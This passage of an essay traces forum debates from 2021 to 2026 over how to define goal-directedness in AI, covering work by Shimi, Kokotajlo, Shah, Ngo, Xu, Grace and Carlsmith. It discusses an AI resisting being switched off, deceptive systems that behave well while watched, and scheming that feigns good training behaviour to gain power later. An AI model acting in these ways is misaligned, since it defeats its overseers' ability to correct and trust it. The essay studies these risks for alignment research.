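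The authors must have decided on other grounds, which they stated fairly openly. Their main objection to the intentional stance was that nobody had made it formal, for example by saying how many errors a good explanation may contain. People also apply the stance far too freely. Users became attached to ELIZA, an early program with a very simple mechanism that picked out keywords and turned a person's statements into questions. The authors objected that Ngo's list describes how goal-directedness arises more than what follows from it, and so gives less help in predicting what a system will do. Yet they had just found the list satisfactory on explainability, the test concerned with prediction. They also found no source besides Ngo that made self-awareness a condition.

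A preference for formal definitions is reasonable, because people can prove things about a formula, as Kosoy did, and see exactly where it needs repair. For example, one could try to add far-sightedness to Kosoy's measure by restricting the utility functions to those that depend on distant events. Ngo's criteria offer no comparable way to measure coherence. The most "promising" proposal also needn't have the best current score, since the word refers to what a proposal might become. But formality wasn't one of the five tests, and Shimi had said at the outset that an informal breakdown of the concept would count as progress and that Kosoy's definition "doesn't seem to completely deconfuse goal-directedness", though it might be enough for Kosoy's own research.

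The tests didn't eliminate any proposal, even though the intentional stance and Kosoy's measure both failed the one on far-sightedness. The authors used the tests as headings for a discussion, and when a proposal didn't address a test, they treated that as a gap to fill. The scores also partly reflect where the tests came from. The authors suggested that the intentional stance may have done well because Dennett's book was such a large part of the literature. The same applies to Ngo's proposal, since they had cited his criteria of scale and flexibility as sources for two of the tests.

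Taken literally, the tests also imply that a more goal-directed system must generalize better, have longer-term goals and be more efficient than a less goal-directed one. A person adapts to far more kinds of change than a Go program, but the program moves more efficiently towards a win at Go, so neither can be more goal-directed than the other. Unless the two are exactly equal, goal-directedness must be at most a partial ordering, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. The authors had allowed for this possibility but didn't develop it, and both of their favoured proposals tend towards measuring goal-directedness with a single number.

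They did connect some of the definitions. They were unsure whether Fernandez had known of Dennett's work, but they showed that his reply to Shah could serve as a version of the intentional stance, and that Tegmark's definition and the calculations of Orseau and colleagues belonged with it. Kosoy had separately suggested that goal-directed intelligence might formalise the same stance. Both favourites can therefore be seen as attempts to turn Dennett's idea into mathematics, a more definite research direction than the scattered posts had offered. They only sorted the structural definitions. They could say which tests Ngo's criteria met and why the literature is divided over thermostats, but readers could accept all of that and still disagree about whether goals require search or only behaviour counts.

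## The dispute over the review's method

*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* took its tests from what other people had written about goal-directedness. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given feedback on a draft, objected in the first comment. He wanted to start from the arguments about AI risk and ask what goal-directedness would have to be for those arguments to make sense. Shah shared this view, and Ngo raised a separate objection. Shimi answered Kokotajlo in the thread and again on 19 January 2021, the day after the review, in the post *Against the Backward Approach to Goal-Directedness*.

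### Starting from the risk arguments

Kokotajlo's objection has three steps:

1. Alignment researchers want a definition of goal-directedness because the standard arguments about AI risk use the concept.
2. They should therefore look for a definition on which those arguments make sense.
3. If there is no such definition, the arguments are wrong, which would be good news.

On this view, the number of writers who share an intuition matters little. Neuroscientists who study rats pressing levers have good reasons for their definition of "goal-directed", but those reasons have nothing to do with whether an AI would resist being switched off.

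The second step needs care because a typical risk argument uses the concept of goal-directedness twice. It claims that people will build goal-directed AI, and that goal-directed AI with a slightly wrong goal will seek power. Calling a system goal-directed only if it seeks power would guarantee the second claim, but the first would then be that people will build power-seeking AI, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. A very broad definition has the opposite problem. If thermostats count, people have already built goal-directed systems, but most of these don't seek power. The definition therefore has to make both claims plausible at once.

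The third step overlooks the possibility that the arguments fail on every definition of goal-directedness but work with some other concept in its place. Shimi allows for this in the post, but was betting that goal-directedness was the right concept to study.

Kokotajlo also asked why the review hadn't discussed the obvious definition. He described a model case, a system that explicitly represents a possible future state of the world, considers a range of plans, judges how well each would bring that state about, and follows one of them. Under his definition, calling any other system goal-directed means saying it is "relevantly similar" to this one. He liked this definition partly because "relevantly" makes people say what they want the concept for.

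Shimi thought this was close to Dennett's intentional stance, with the perfectly rational agent as the model case and similarity measured by how well the comparison predicts behaviour. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but noted that Dennett has already chosen which similarity matters. Someone who cares about what happens inside a system would choose a different one.

### Shah's version of the objection

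The review briefly answers a doubt about explainability that Shah raised in a comment on the draft. It argues that a system that is easy to explain by its goals behaves in ways that fit basic human intuitions, so people should put more trust in the scenarios they imagine for it. The review offers this as one way in which explainable systems might be more dangerous. But the argument seems to show only that people can predict such systems better, since a scenario in which the system turns out to be harmless would deserve the same extra trust.

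Shah returned to the subject in issue 135 of the Alignment Newsletter, on 27 January. He accepted that looking for definitions that satisfy the five criteria could be a useful research strategy, but he would ultimately choose the definition that makes the AI risk argument work best. His position is easier to defend than Kokotajlo's first comment because it lets researchers get their ideas from anywhere.

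### Shimi's bet

Shimi agreed with Kokotajlo that the research was ultimately meant to make sense of the arguments about AI risk and the proposals for building AI without goals. But Shimi thought it would be extremely hard to prove that *no* property makes the arguments work, and had little hope of settling the question directly.

Shimi's plan was to start with the intuitions. People who invoke goal-directedness seem to refer to a cluster of similar concepts. Researchers could formalise that cluster in a way that satisfies most people, then check whether the risk arguments work with the formal version. If they did, the problem would be solved. If they didn't, Shimi would take this as strong evidence that the arguments fail in general, on the bet that they work for the cluster only if they work for other definitions, and vice versa. Shimi predicted that they would work for some definition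 close to the cluster, but was less certain what a system with little goal-directedness would look like and whether it could compete with systems that had more.

The review's method is much more reliable for showing that some definition of goal-directedness makes the arguments work than for showing that none does. One example is enough to establish the first claim, however it was found. To establish the second, a researcher would have to rule out every candidate, and the failure of one cluster of definitions rules out only that cluster. That failure is weak evidence about definitions that nobody had thought of or that sound odd in ordinary speech.

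Kokotajlo found Shimi's reply fairly satisfying, but thought that trying to find a concept that makes the arguments work would give even better evidence. If people tried hard and failed, that would count against the arguments. He thought that formalising what others seem to be talking about also gives evidence, but that this evidence is weaker, or at best complementary. Even if the arguments failed on Shimi's definition, he expected to stay unsatisfied until someone, perhaps himself, had made a serious attempt to rescue them.

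Shimi's point about difficulty is a reply to a demand for proof, which Kokotajlo wasn't making. It isn't a reason to start with the intuitions rather than the arguments.

### The case against working backwards

*Against the Backward Approach to Goal-Directedness* gives such a reason. Shimi began the research after reading Shah's four posts and planned to work from both ends. The forward approach was to formalise intuitions about goal-directedness, and the backward approach was to work out which property the arguments about AI risk rely on. Shimi expected the two to meet in the middle, but gradually lost interest in the backward approach and stopped working on it. Only Campolo and Collman had heard about the plan until Kokotajlo's comment prompted Shimi to write it down.

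In the post, Shimi tried the backward approach on Omohundro's claims about what almost any goal-seeking AI will do. One claim is that such an AI will improve itself. Shimi thought this assumes that a goal-directed system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. Shimi found the same assumption in the claim that the AI will become more rational, and thought it was also present in the rest of Omohundro's list and, as far as Shimi knew, in every risk argument that uses goal-directedness. On this view, working backwards from the arguments leads to the same property that the forward approach is trying to formalise, so one might as well study the intuitions directly.

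This seems to give up too early, as the argument about the off switch shows. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot wins 90% of its games and has time for 100 more. Someone comes to switch it off, and stopping them would take as long as one game. If the robot's goal covers all its future games, stopping the person is worth 99 × 0.9 = 89.1 expected wins, and letting them go ahead is worth none. But if the goal covers only the game in progress, and the person is willing to wait until it ends, the robot gains nothing by interfering.

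The argument therefore works only if the robot's goal extends past the moment of shutdown. The robot must also be able to work out what the switch does and act on this the first time somebody reaches for it, which is a kind of generalization. The goal must predict what the robot will do, but it doesn't have to predict this *better* than a mechanistic account would, which is the comparison in the review's test of explainability. Finally, the robot must be strong or clever enough to stop the person, whereas under the review's criteria a definition should require only a minimal ability to achieve the goal.

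Someone who started from this argument would keep far-sightedness and generalization, and would probably drop the comparison with mechanistic explanations. They could leave ability out of the definition by adding it to the argument as a separate premise. These are definite conclusions about the five tests, and they support Shah's doubt about explainability. Other arguments might need different properties, so settling the matter would require going through more of them.

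In another discussion of the project, a commenter gave a practical reason for starting from a concept's intended use. A general theory of abstraction, for example, would have to work in as many cases as possible. Someone who uses the concept for only one or two problems might need much less, and working out what those problems require could save them from building the general theory. Shimi conceded that the project was probably trying to capture the intuitive concept of goal-directedness, since many of its examples came from humans, but didn't want to focus only on humans.

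### How the two sides came together

Shimi's post proposes first writing a definition, then testing it against philosophical intuitions, and finally testing it against the arguments about AI risk. Shimi guessed that Shah had a similar picture but put more weight on the last step, which Shah confirmed in the comments. He suspected that Kokotajlo was in the same position, and that his demand was about what the research should produce rather than how to organise it.

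Kokotajlo still worried about the middle step. If a definition has to pass a test against intuitions, researchers might reject one that works for the risk arguments, or never find it. He thought intuitions should guide the search but not serve as a test. Shimi replied that they seemed to agree, and that a definition that discards some intuitions but applies to the risk arguments would be "totally fine". Shimi didn't accept all the intuitions either, but thought that together they pointed in the right direction.

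This is a large concession, because if a definition can fail the test against intuitions and still be acceptable, its acceptance depends on the risk arguments, which is what Kokotajlo and Shah had asked for. The remaining disagreement was about what to work on over the next few months.

Ngo doubted that the two approaches were distinct. He asked which intuitions the forward approach was supposed to use. Intuitions about humans alone would probably miss important ideas, but anyone who included intuitions about superintelligent machines would already be thinking about the cases in the risk arguments. He agreed that working backwards would fail if the aim was to find one fundamental property, but he thought this was the wrong aim, since nobody expects a formal definition of tables or democracy. He thought it was often better to treat a complex concept as a loose cluster of traits, decide which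 are worth keeping, study how those affect one another, and then break down each trait in the same way. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering.

Ngo considered his own approach a backward one and described it in four steps. First, people could build AI that is dangerous in a way that intuitively involves agency. Second, such systems would share certain kinds of thinking, such as making long-term plans. Third, researchers can study that thinking to identify traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the system's capabilities. Fourth, they can try to design training that prevents those traits. Shimi thought the field was still at the third step and didn't understand the traits well enough to begin the fourth.

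Shimi gave up the main claim of his post *Against the Backward Approach* in its comments. He told Ngo that the distinction between forward and backward had been feeling shakier by the day, and that Ngo's point "finally puts it out of its misery".

The remaining difference was that Shimi still believed there is probably a basic concept of goal-directedness that people can adapt to different uses, and that it would be more efficient to find this concept first and then fit it to alignment. Shimi's model was the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who has written on knowledge and causation. According to an interview that Shimi quoted, Halpern works through the philosophers' puzzles, writes a formal version of the concept, and then alters it to suit a particular problem, even if the result looks strange beside ordinary language. The example partly supports both sides, because Halpern begins with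 a core idea, but the interview also stresses that a specific problem determines what counts as a right answer.

### Predicting systems that nobody has built

Ngo also complained about how the review treated his own six criteria. Its authors had objected that the criteria describe how goal-directedness emerges more than what it leads to. Ngo replied that a definition might help predict how a system will behave from how people trained it, before anyone has seen it act, or help predict what an existing system will do next from what it has done so far. He gave three reasons for thinking the first kind of prediction more important.

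First, no artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) existed in January 2021, so nobody could observe how one behaves. Judging how likely such systems are to be goal-directed therefore requires discussing how the trait would arise. Second, a deceptive system might behave well while people are watching, so its past behaviour could mislead them. Third, if people build a dangerously goal-directed system, they will need to know what in the training caused this so they can change it.

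Shimi rejected the distinction. In Shimi's view, a good definition should let people check a particular system's level of goal-directedness, either by interpretability (studying the inside of a trained network) or by formal verification. It should then tell them broadly what a system with that level will do. Training matters because it determines which levels are possible or likely, but Shimi thought researchers could study this only once they had a definition to check for.

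On deception, Shimi answered that the review's intuitions were never limited to observed behaviour. An overseer who could check for goal-directedness inside a network might be able to steer training away from deception. Shimi compared this to Hubinger's hopes for myopia, the property of caring only about the near future. On the third reason, Shimi agreed that understanding how goal-directedness emerges would be crucial.

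Ngo accepted that his two kinds of definition left out the middle ground of looking inside an existing system. But he pointed out that the intentional stance doesn't look inside the system, so his argument still applied to it. This seems right, and it is awkward for Shimi, who favoured the intentional stance. In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi argued that even a purely structural definition would pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways, so it helps to know what those ways are. That is a fair reason to study behaviour, but it doesn't help an overseer whose system is behaving well for the wrong reasons.

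Shimi said the remaining disagreement was about whether to define goal-directedness first and then study how training produces it, or to define it by the kinds of training that produce it. Ngo thought both approaches were incomplete. In practice, people start with a tentative definition, look for examples and counterexamples, adjust the definition and repeat. He wanted the examples to be systems that someone could build. This would exclude "blockhead", an imaginary machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, and presumably the table that lists a move for every position in chess. Ngo said the disagreement was not particularly important and moved the discussion to Shimi's other post.

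His first reason is weaker now that researchers have capable systems to observe. His second has held up better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, though it calls the evidence for deliberate scheming limited and often anecdotal.

### Tests that nobody had to accept

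Shah posted a draft of the newsletter's summary in the review's comments. It described the tests as five properties "that should be true" of a goal-directed system. Shimi asked for a correction, explaining that the authors had extracted the tests from the literature and weren't claiming that they were true. They had put the tests into words to "force" people to discuss them when defining goal-directedness. Shah changed the sentence to say that the review extracts concepts that the literature has identified as properties of goal-directed systems. He also deleted a sentence saying that people often use "goal-directedness" for behaviour and "optimization" for internal mechanisms, because Shimi pointed out that the review gives both kinds of definition for each term.

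The misunderstanding came back in March, when Mark Xu wrote in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* that the review "identifies five properties" of behaviourally goal-directed systems. Shimi commented that the literature focuses and agrees on these properties, but that the review's authors didn't necessarily consider them all necessary or equally important. The mistake is easy to make because the review calls the properties tests, says their purpose is to "falsify" proposals, and then judges four proposals by them.

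Shah's summary also gave more generous verdicts than the review had. The review's authors were disappointed by what the intentional stance had to offer on goals, but Shah thought it did restrict what could count as a goal, since many functions are too complicated ever to be the better explanation of anything. He also thought it would be easy to extend the stance to cover far-sightedness. He judged that the version based on utility maximisation did well on all five criteria, although the review had discussed only one of them for that version. Two careful readings of the same criteria thus gave different results for the same proposals, so the criteria would have needed more precise wording before anyone could treat them as binding, whatever their authors intended.

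A method that draws its tests from the literature also depends on which literature its authors read. When Shimi asked for reading on how actions reveal a goal, one commenter suggested an early essay in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. The essay separates active behaviour, for which the system supplies its own energy, from passive behaviour. It then divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, and purposeful behaviour by whether it relies on negative feedback, in which a system corrects itself according to how far it is from its target. A standard example is a thermostat controlling a heater. If the review had given this tradition as much space as it gave Dennett, it might have produced a sixth test, which thermostats would pass easily. The same commenter had first compared goal-directedness to Heidegger's idea of care, but Shimi had looked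 it up in two reference works and reported understanding nothing in them.

Another commenter suggested that precision matters less if goal-directedness is just a useful category for predicting certain systems, and more if people care about it for its own sake. Shimi agreed that a practical purpose makes it somewhat less necessary to address every philosophical quibble, but thought that a usable definition was still far off and that anyone proposing one should at least get the big intuitions right "or explain why they're wrong".

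The tests can be useful even if nobody endorses them. Someone who proposes a definition that ignores the long term can say so and defend the choice, so readers can see that they disagree about far-sightedness rather than a mathematical detail. This requires authors to go through the list, which nothing obliges them to do. It also can't decide between two definitions whose authors have both given reasonable explanations. That requires agreement on what the definition is for, and Shah's rule of choosing the one that best supports the risk argument would have been enough. Shimi had made checking the risk arguments the last step of the plan, but nobody in these threads did so for any of the review's four proposals.

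## Forum posts after the review, 2021 to 2026: which built on it and which started afresh

The five tests could shape later definitions only if later authors worked through them. The lists of incoming links give a rough idea of how many did.

### Who linked to the reviews

*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* had 22 incoming links listed beneath it in July 2026. Three came from comments, and four posts appeared twice because they are on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. That leaves 15 distinct posts, six of them from 2021 and none later than March 2025. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* had 33 links in April 2024, from 24 distinct posts, none later than November 2022. Up to April 2024, Shah's post had averaged four or five linking posts a year since it appeared, and the review about four.

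Mark Xu makes the clearest use of the review's tests in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, adapting them to what happens inside a system. Another post reuses the review's collection of definitions, and a third cites the review in a footnote as a summary of Dennett. The newsletter issue that summarised the review and Shimi's defence of its method both appeared within days of its publication. A 2024 post about reinforcement-learning policies accompanies a research paper.

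The remaining nine posts are mostly about other things. They include a funder's list of grants, two introductions to AI safety for general readers, and an experiment on whether language models plan their next paragraph. These probably mention the review in passing or as background. Three have titles closer to the review's subject (purpose, the mathematics of roles and goals, and agency in language models), so they may use more of it.

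These numbers count links, so they can overstate or understate how much later posts used the review. Xu's post links to the review but takes its wording of the five tests from Shah's newsletter. Shimi's own next attempt at formalising goal-directedness names the review and builds on its tests, but it isn't on the list.

### The tests applied to mechanism

Xu wrote the post at MIRI with guidance from Hubinger, and wanted a structural counterpart to the behavioural idea of goal-directedness. Xu explains the difference using finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. At each step, a deterministic automaton has exactly one next state, while a nondeterministic one may have several and accepts the string if any path ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, which can be far larger. For example, to accept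 strings of ones and zeros whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024.

If somebody built the machine with 1,024 states, the shortest description of what it does would be the nondeterministic one, although nothing inside it would be nondeterministic. In Xu's terms, it would be behaviourally nondeterministic and mechanistically deterministic. Similarly, a system might act as if it had a goal without containing one.

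Xu calls a system mechanistically goal-directed, roughly, if one can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. Four of the tests carry over. The part that holds the goal should be compact. Describing the system by its goal should help to predict its internal structure. The optimisation process should be able to achieve the goal in many environments, and it should pursue the goal efficiently. (Shah's summary had shortened the test about competence to efficiency alone. Xu put some of the missing half back by also asking for a minimum level of competence on the behavioural side.)

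Xu left out far-sightedness, arguing that far-sighted agents are more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed. Two otherwise identical agents can differ in far-sightedness because of a single number, the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its full value. With a factor of 0.999, it counts for about 90%. Shimi commented that far-sightedness had seemed to be more a property of internal structure than of behaviour. That is compatible with Xu's argument, because if one internal setting controls how far ahead an agent looks, it can vary while everything that makes the agent goal-directed stays the same.

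The most original part of *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* is its conjectures, which would connect behavioural and structural definitions. The main one is that a system that behaves in a goal-directed way will also have a goal-directed mechanism. Xu expects the conjectures to need extra assumptions, perhaps that the goals are complicated enough and the environments varied enough.

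| What an observer sees | What Xu conjectures about the mechanism or the goal |
|---|---|
| The system tends to achieve its goal | It optimises explicitly |
| It achieves the goal efficiently | It applies a lot of optimisation power |
| It achieves the goal reliably | Its optimisation process is robust |
| It seems to have one of a few likely goals | It represents that goal explicitly |
| The goal generalises in a desirable way | The goal uses high-level concepts |
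| The goal is large in scale and long-term | The goal is simple |

Without further assumptions, a table of a chess program's moves would be a counterexample to the conjecture about explicit optimisation. Campolo's maze calculation suggests why varied environments might rule out such a table, since it grows with every new square and a search procedure doesn't. AlphaGo's policy network is a harder case because it chooses good moves without the tree search, in a game with far too many positions for a table. Either it has learned some search of its own or the conjecture needs to be more precise. Xu lists a version of this as an open question, asking how much "cached optimization" rules of thumb can hold.

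If the conjectures are right, the distinction between behavioural and structural definitions matters much less for advanced AI, because both would pick out the same systems. The review had sorted definitions into these two groups without proposing any such link between them. Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures, at least for systems that are competent and generalise well enough. But Shimi disputed an example in which two maze-solving programs, one using rules of thumb and the other a search, behave identically, because they may do so in the mazes somebody has tried but will probably differ in others. This is a good correction, and the probable difference is also why an overseer would want to know which program is which.

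The four posts that link to Xu's are all from 2021.

### Shimi's formulas

In March 2021 Shimi published *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, a rewrite of a post that had offered a definition. Shimi imagined an observer with unlimited computing power who knows everything a system would do in a finite set of simulated environments. Even this observer would need to know what to look for, so Shimi proposed a short list of measurements, three of which come from the review's tests of explainability, generalization and competence. Like Xu, Shimi left out far-sightedness.

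In this post, a goal is a set of target states for each environment. To deal with the vacuity problem, Shimi requires a goal's Kolmogorov complexity to be no greater than the system's. This is meant to exclude goals such as "reach whatever state this system reaches", because a program for that goal would have to contain the system and run it.

The measure of generalization is the share of starting points from which the system reaches a target state, minus a correction for how easily random moves would get there. The average includes only starting points from which the goal is reachable. Suppose a system starts once in each of four mazes, with made-up values for the correction:

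| Goal | Mazes in which the system reaches it | Correction for easy goals | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | 3 of 4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Reach the north-east corner | 1 of 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Be anywhere in the maze | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

The exit is clearly the best candidate for this system's goal. Shimi tentatively proposed calling something *the* goal if it had about twice the generalization of any rival, and otherwise concluding that the system had no clear goal. Efficiency is the number of steps the best policy would need divided by the number the system takes, so a system that takes 20 steps where 10 would do scores 0.5.

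To measure explainability, the observer trains a program on the goal by reinforcement learning. The program only has to beat random choice by a certain amount. It assigns a value to each available action. The error at each step is the difference in value between the best action and the one the system chose, divided by the best action's value. The observer also checks how often a simple mechanistic model picks the same action as the system. Comparing the two results shows whether the goal or the mechanism explains the system better.

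John Wentworth first objected to the term "sufficient statistics" in the title. In statistics, a sufficient statistic summarises everything in the data that bears on some question. If numbers come from a normal distribution, for instance, the sample's mean and variance contain all the information the sample has about the next number. To justify the term, Shimi would have had to show that nothing beyond the proposed statistics could bear on a system's goal-directedness, and Shimi didn't attempt this in the post.

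Wentworth then objected to the formulas themselves. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 8, for an error of 20%. Adding 90 to every value leaves the preferences unchanged, but the best action is now worth 100 and the chosen one 98, so the error falls to 2%. The goal now seems to explain the system ten times better, though neither has changed. Wentworth saw this as a symptom of a wider problem. If several formulas seem to capture an intuition equally well, whoever picks one has only found a proxy, and proxies break down once somebody optimises for them.

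Shimi came to agree after a private conversation. The constraints on a formula are like a set of equations, and if they have many solutions, it is misleading to present one of them as *the* solution. The objection also applies to the review. Its tests were specific enough to help researchers come up with formulas, but too loose to narrow them down to one, so two researchers could follow the tests and end up with conflicting measures.

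Another commenter asked whether a lower score meant a safer AI. Shimi would not combine the measurements into a single score, but thought that a system with one goal far ahead of the others on generalization was more likely to cause the problems Shah had associated with goals. The commenter preferred to call every AI goal-directed, because people build AI to pursue their own goals. But the word would then not distinguish one AI from another, which was the purpose of the exercise.

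### What became of the project

Shimi soon changed position on method as well. Shimi had argued that clarifying a concept should always start from its applications, but also that work on goal-directedness should not. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi acknowledged the inconsistency, withdrew the second claim ("In summary, I was wrong"), and went through the uses of a definition to see what each required of it. This was close to what Kokotajlo had asked for in his first comment on the review.

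Shimi still focused on behaviour in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. A commenter objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of, for example to deceive people, so it is hard to see which behaviours a definition could rule out. Shimi's first reaction was that such a system must eventually act towards its goal to achieve it. This is true, but an overseer needs to detect the deception before then. Shimi wasn't sure that anyone could detect it by looking inside the system either.

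By January 2022, another researcher was continuing the work. On LessWrong, *Goal-directedness: my baseline beliefs* announced a project supervised by Shimi and funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. Its author wrote that the review's definitions had considerably reduced the initial workload, and that Kosoy's was particularly useful because it might be computable in toy examples. Of the review's five themes, the author was drawn to explainability, the idea that a system is goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behaviour more simply than a mechanistic description does.

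The author saw that this makes goal-directedness depend on what the observer knows. Imagine an agent that collects some of a set of identical-looking objects and ignores the rest. Its choices look random, but if the objects differ in some hidden property, "it collects the ones with the property" is a short and accurate explanation. An observer who discovers the property will find the agent more goal-directed, although the agent hasn't changed. The author hoped for a measure that comes in degrees and varies only slightly when the environment, the behaviour or the available information varies slightly.

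A commenter suggested measuring goal-directedness by how wide a system's range of starting points is compared with the range of end states it reaches, an idea close to Flint's. The commenter added that animals also avoid bad states, but the author worried that including this would make the measure depend on competence, since a zebra that swims across a river as fast as it can should count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it. The review had accommodated the same intuition by requiring only minimal ideal accomplishment, but the author's reply doesn't mention that test.

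The post became part of the sequence *Goal-directedness via explanations*. The sequence's introduction describes "an ongoing attempt" to formalise the concept, as an eventual foundation for analysing the arguments about AI risk. Explainability had thus gone from one of five tests to the basis of a research programme, although Shah had doubted that it would reveal much about risk. The programme had not produced an agreed definition by the end of 2024, when LessWrong's page on the topic still included a call for one.

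### Dennett without the tests

The review's other visible contribution was to help people read Dennett. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) explains a chapter of Dennett's later book at length. jbkjr did the work as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk under Ngo's supervision, and Shimi commented on a draft. In a footnote, jbkjr calls the review the most detailed existing summary of Dennett they could find. The post doesn't otherwise use the review, and its conclusions come directly from Dennett.

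One of the chapter's arguments is that a thermostat's internal state hardly fixes what its beliefs are about. If someone connected its control mechanism to a water tank or a train, its belief that the room is too cold would become a belief about the water level or the train's speed. A device with eyes and several ways of acting would notice such a switch and respond to its new surroundings. Dennett saw no point between thermostats and people at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

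Dennett also imagines Martians clever enough to predict people from physics alone. They would not need to think of us as having beliefs, but would be missing a pattern that really exists in our behaviour. So which stance is useful depends on the observer, but how well a stance works for a given observer is objective. This partly answers the worry that goal-directedness exists only in the observer's mind. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that people should stop arguing about whether future AI systems "will be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat a particular system as one, given what they know. By this standard, a language model is an agent under a given prompt if it behaves like one with that prompt and nobody has a better way of predicting it.

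The author noticed a gap that the review had found in its discussion of restricted goals. In Dennett's method, an observer infers a system's beliefs partly from what is relevant to its desires, and its desires partly from its beliefs. With people, the observer can break this circle by assuming that they want food, safety and so on. An AI may not want any of these, so the observer has no obvious starting point.

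Shah's comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* raised a central objection to defining goal-directedness by the intentional stance. The argument for AI risk has to explain why a system would do something new and catastrophic after people deploy it, and the usual explanation is that the system is goal-directed and has the wrong goal. If "goal-directed" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system well, this doesn't explain the behavior, because we still need to know why the stance predicts it well. Shah thought that anyone who accepts the definition should conclude that AI risk wasn't really about agency.

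This is a better objection than Shah's doubts about the draft of the review, because it identifies what a definition based on prediction leaves out. Knowing that a person's behaviour fits a grammar doesn't explain how the person produces sentences. An explanation would have to cover how training produces systems that the stance fits, or what such systems contain, and Xu's conjectures were an attempt at the latter. Eleni Angelou's *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) returned to Dennett again. Angelou argued that researchers already use the vocabulary of beliefs and desires throughout their experiments on language models but lack a theory to justify it. The post doesn't appear among the review's incoming links.

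### Grace's reply to Shah

Katja Grace published *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* two months after the review. The post responds directly to Shah's post on coherence and mentions related arguments by Ngo and Drexler, but it does not mention the review. Grace warned at the start that she had not read everything on the topic, even on LessWrong.

Grace made two objections to Shah's claim that knowing a system is a maximiser implies nothing about its behaviour. The first was that coherence might change how likely different behaviours are without ruling any out. The second was that a system isn't coherent just because someone can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour, since that function may have nothing to do with the preferences that drive it.

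Grace's example is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered, which wastes at least $52 a year. If the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, and so do the people who made it, although an observer could also explain its choices by supposing that it just enjoys agreeing to things.

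Two parked cars are another example. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect only the second couple to settle their disagreement and drive off.

Grace thinks that removing such conflicts will usually make a system more goal-directed in Shah's sense. An agent that values a red ball at anything between 10 and 15 blue ones will probably settle on a figure like 12. It is much less likely to come to value some exact sequence of trades, as Shah's contrived utility functions would require. An agent also gets more done when it stops working against itself. But Grace cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure to remove these conflicts is, that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and that a system without anything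 like preferences might not be subject to the pressure at all.

Grace's objections to Shah seem right, but they assume that AI has preferences to begin with, and Shah had wanted people to state that assumption. The review's tests would have helped to show where the argument is strong. Grace gives good reasons to expect more efficiency but no particular reason to expect longer-term goals. An assistant with perfectly consistent preferences might care only about this week's gym bill. The conclusion that coherence pushes towards risk, which Grace drew "at least weakly", therefore depends heavily on how far into the future the AI's preferences already extend.

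The vocabulary was still unsettled. Grace labelled the property "goal-directed" with "Rohin" as a subscript, and described it as roughly what seems intuitively goal-directed, including acquiring resources. Rohin Shah had treated acquiring resources as a consequence. Grace was inclined to use "goal-directed" without the subscript for pursuing goals in the most basic sense.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

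Joe Carlsmith discussed goal-directedness in a long 2023 report about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. People who discuss such an AI tend to picture it as having one part that holds a goal and another that pursues whatever goal is there, so that training could change the goal without changing the part that pursues it. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In messy goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and local rules, and it may be impossible to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

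In one example, Bob cares deeply about animals but takes a job at a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred, who works there too, doesn't care about animals and loves the work. They are equally strong and intelligent, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion distracts him and makes him hesitate. Bob's values and abilities are mixed together. If an AI's are too, a schemer might perform noticeably worse in training than a system that likes the task, and training couldn't turn an honest system into a schemer just by altering one small part.

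Carlsmith doesn't cite Shah's posts or the review here. The closest earlier idea is Xu's separation of a system into a goal and an optimisation process, which is almost the same as Carlsmith's slot and engine. Carlsmith thanks Hubinger for discussing a related point, and Hubinger had guided Xu's work and commented on the review. But the most likely common source is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which describes optimisers as having an explicit objective and a search process, so the resemblance doesn't show that Carlsmith drew on the review.

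Carlsmith's discussion also shows that two of the tests, efficiency and generalization, can favor different agents. A bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb is more efficient, and will often beat one who reasons out every trade. But the same rules may fail badly in another market, such as cryptocurrency, where the slower trader can adapt. Under the review's account, both qualities should increase with goal-directedness, and it gives no way to rank the two traders. Carlsmith expects this trade-off for any mind with limited resources that has seen a limited range of environments, which includes every AI that anyone will build.

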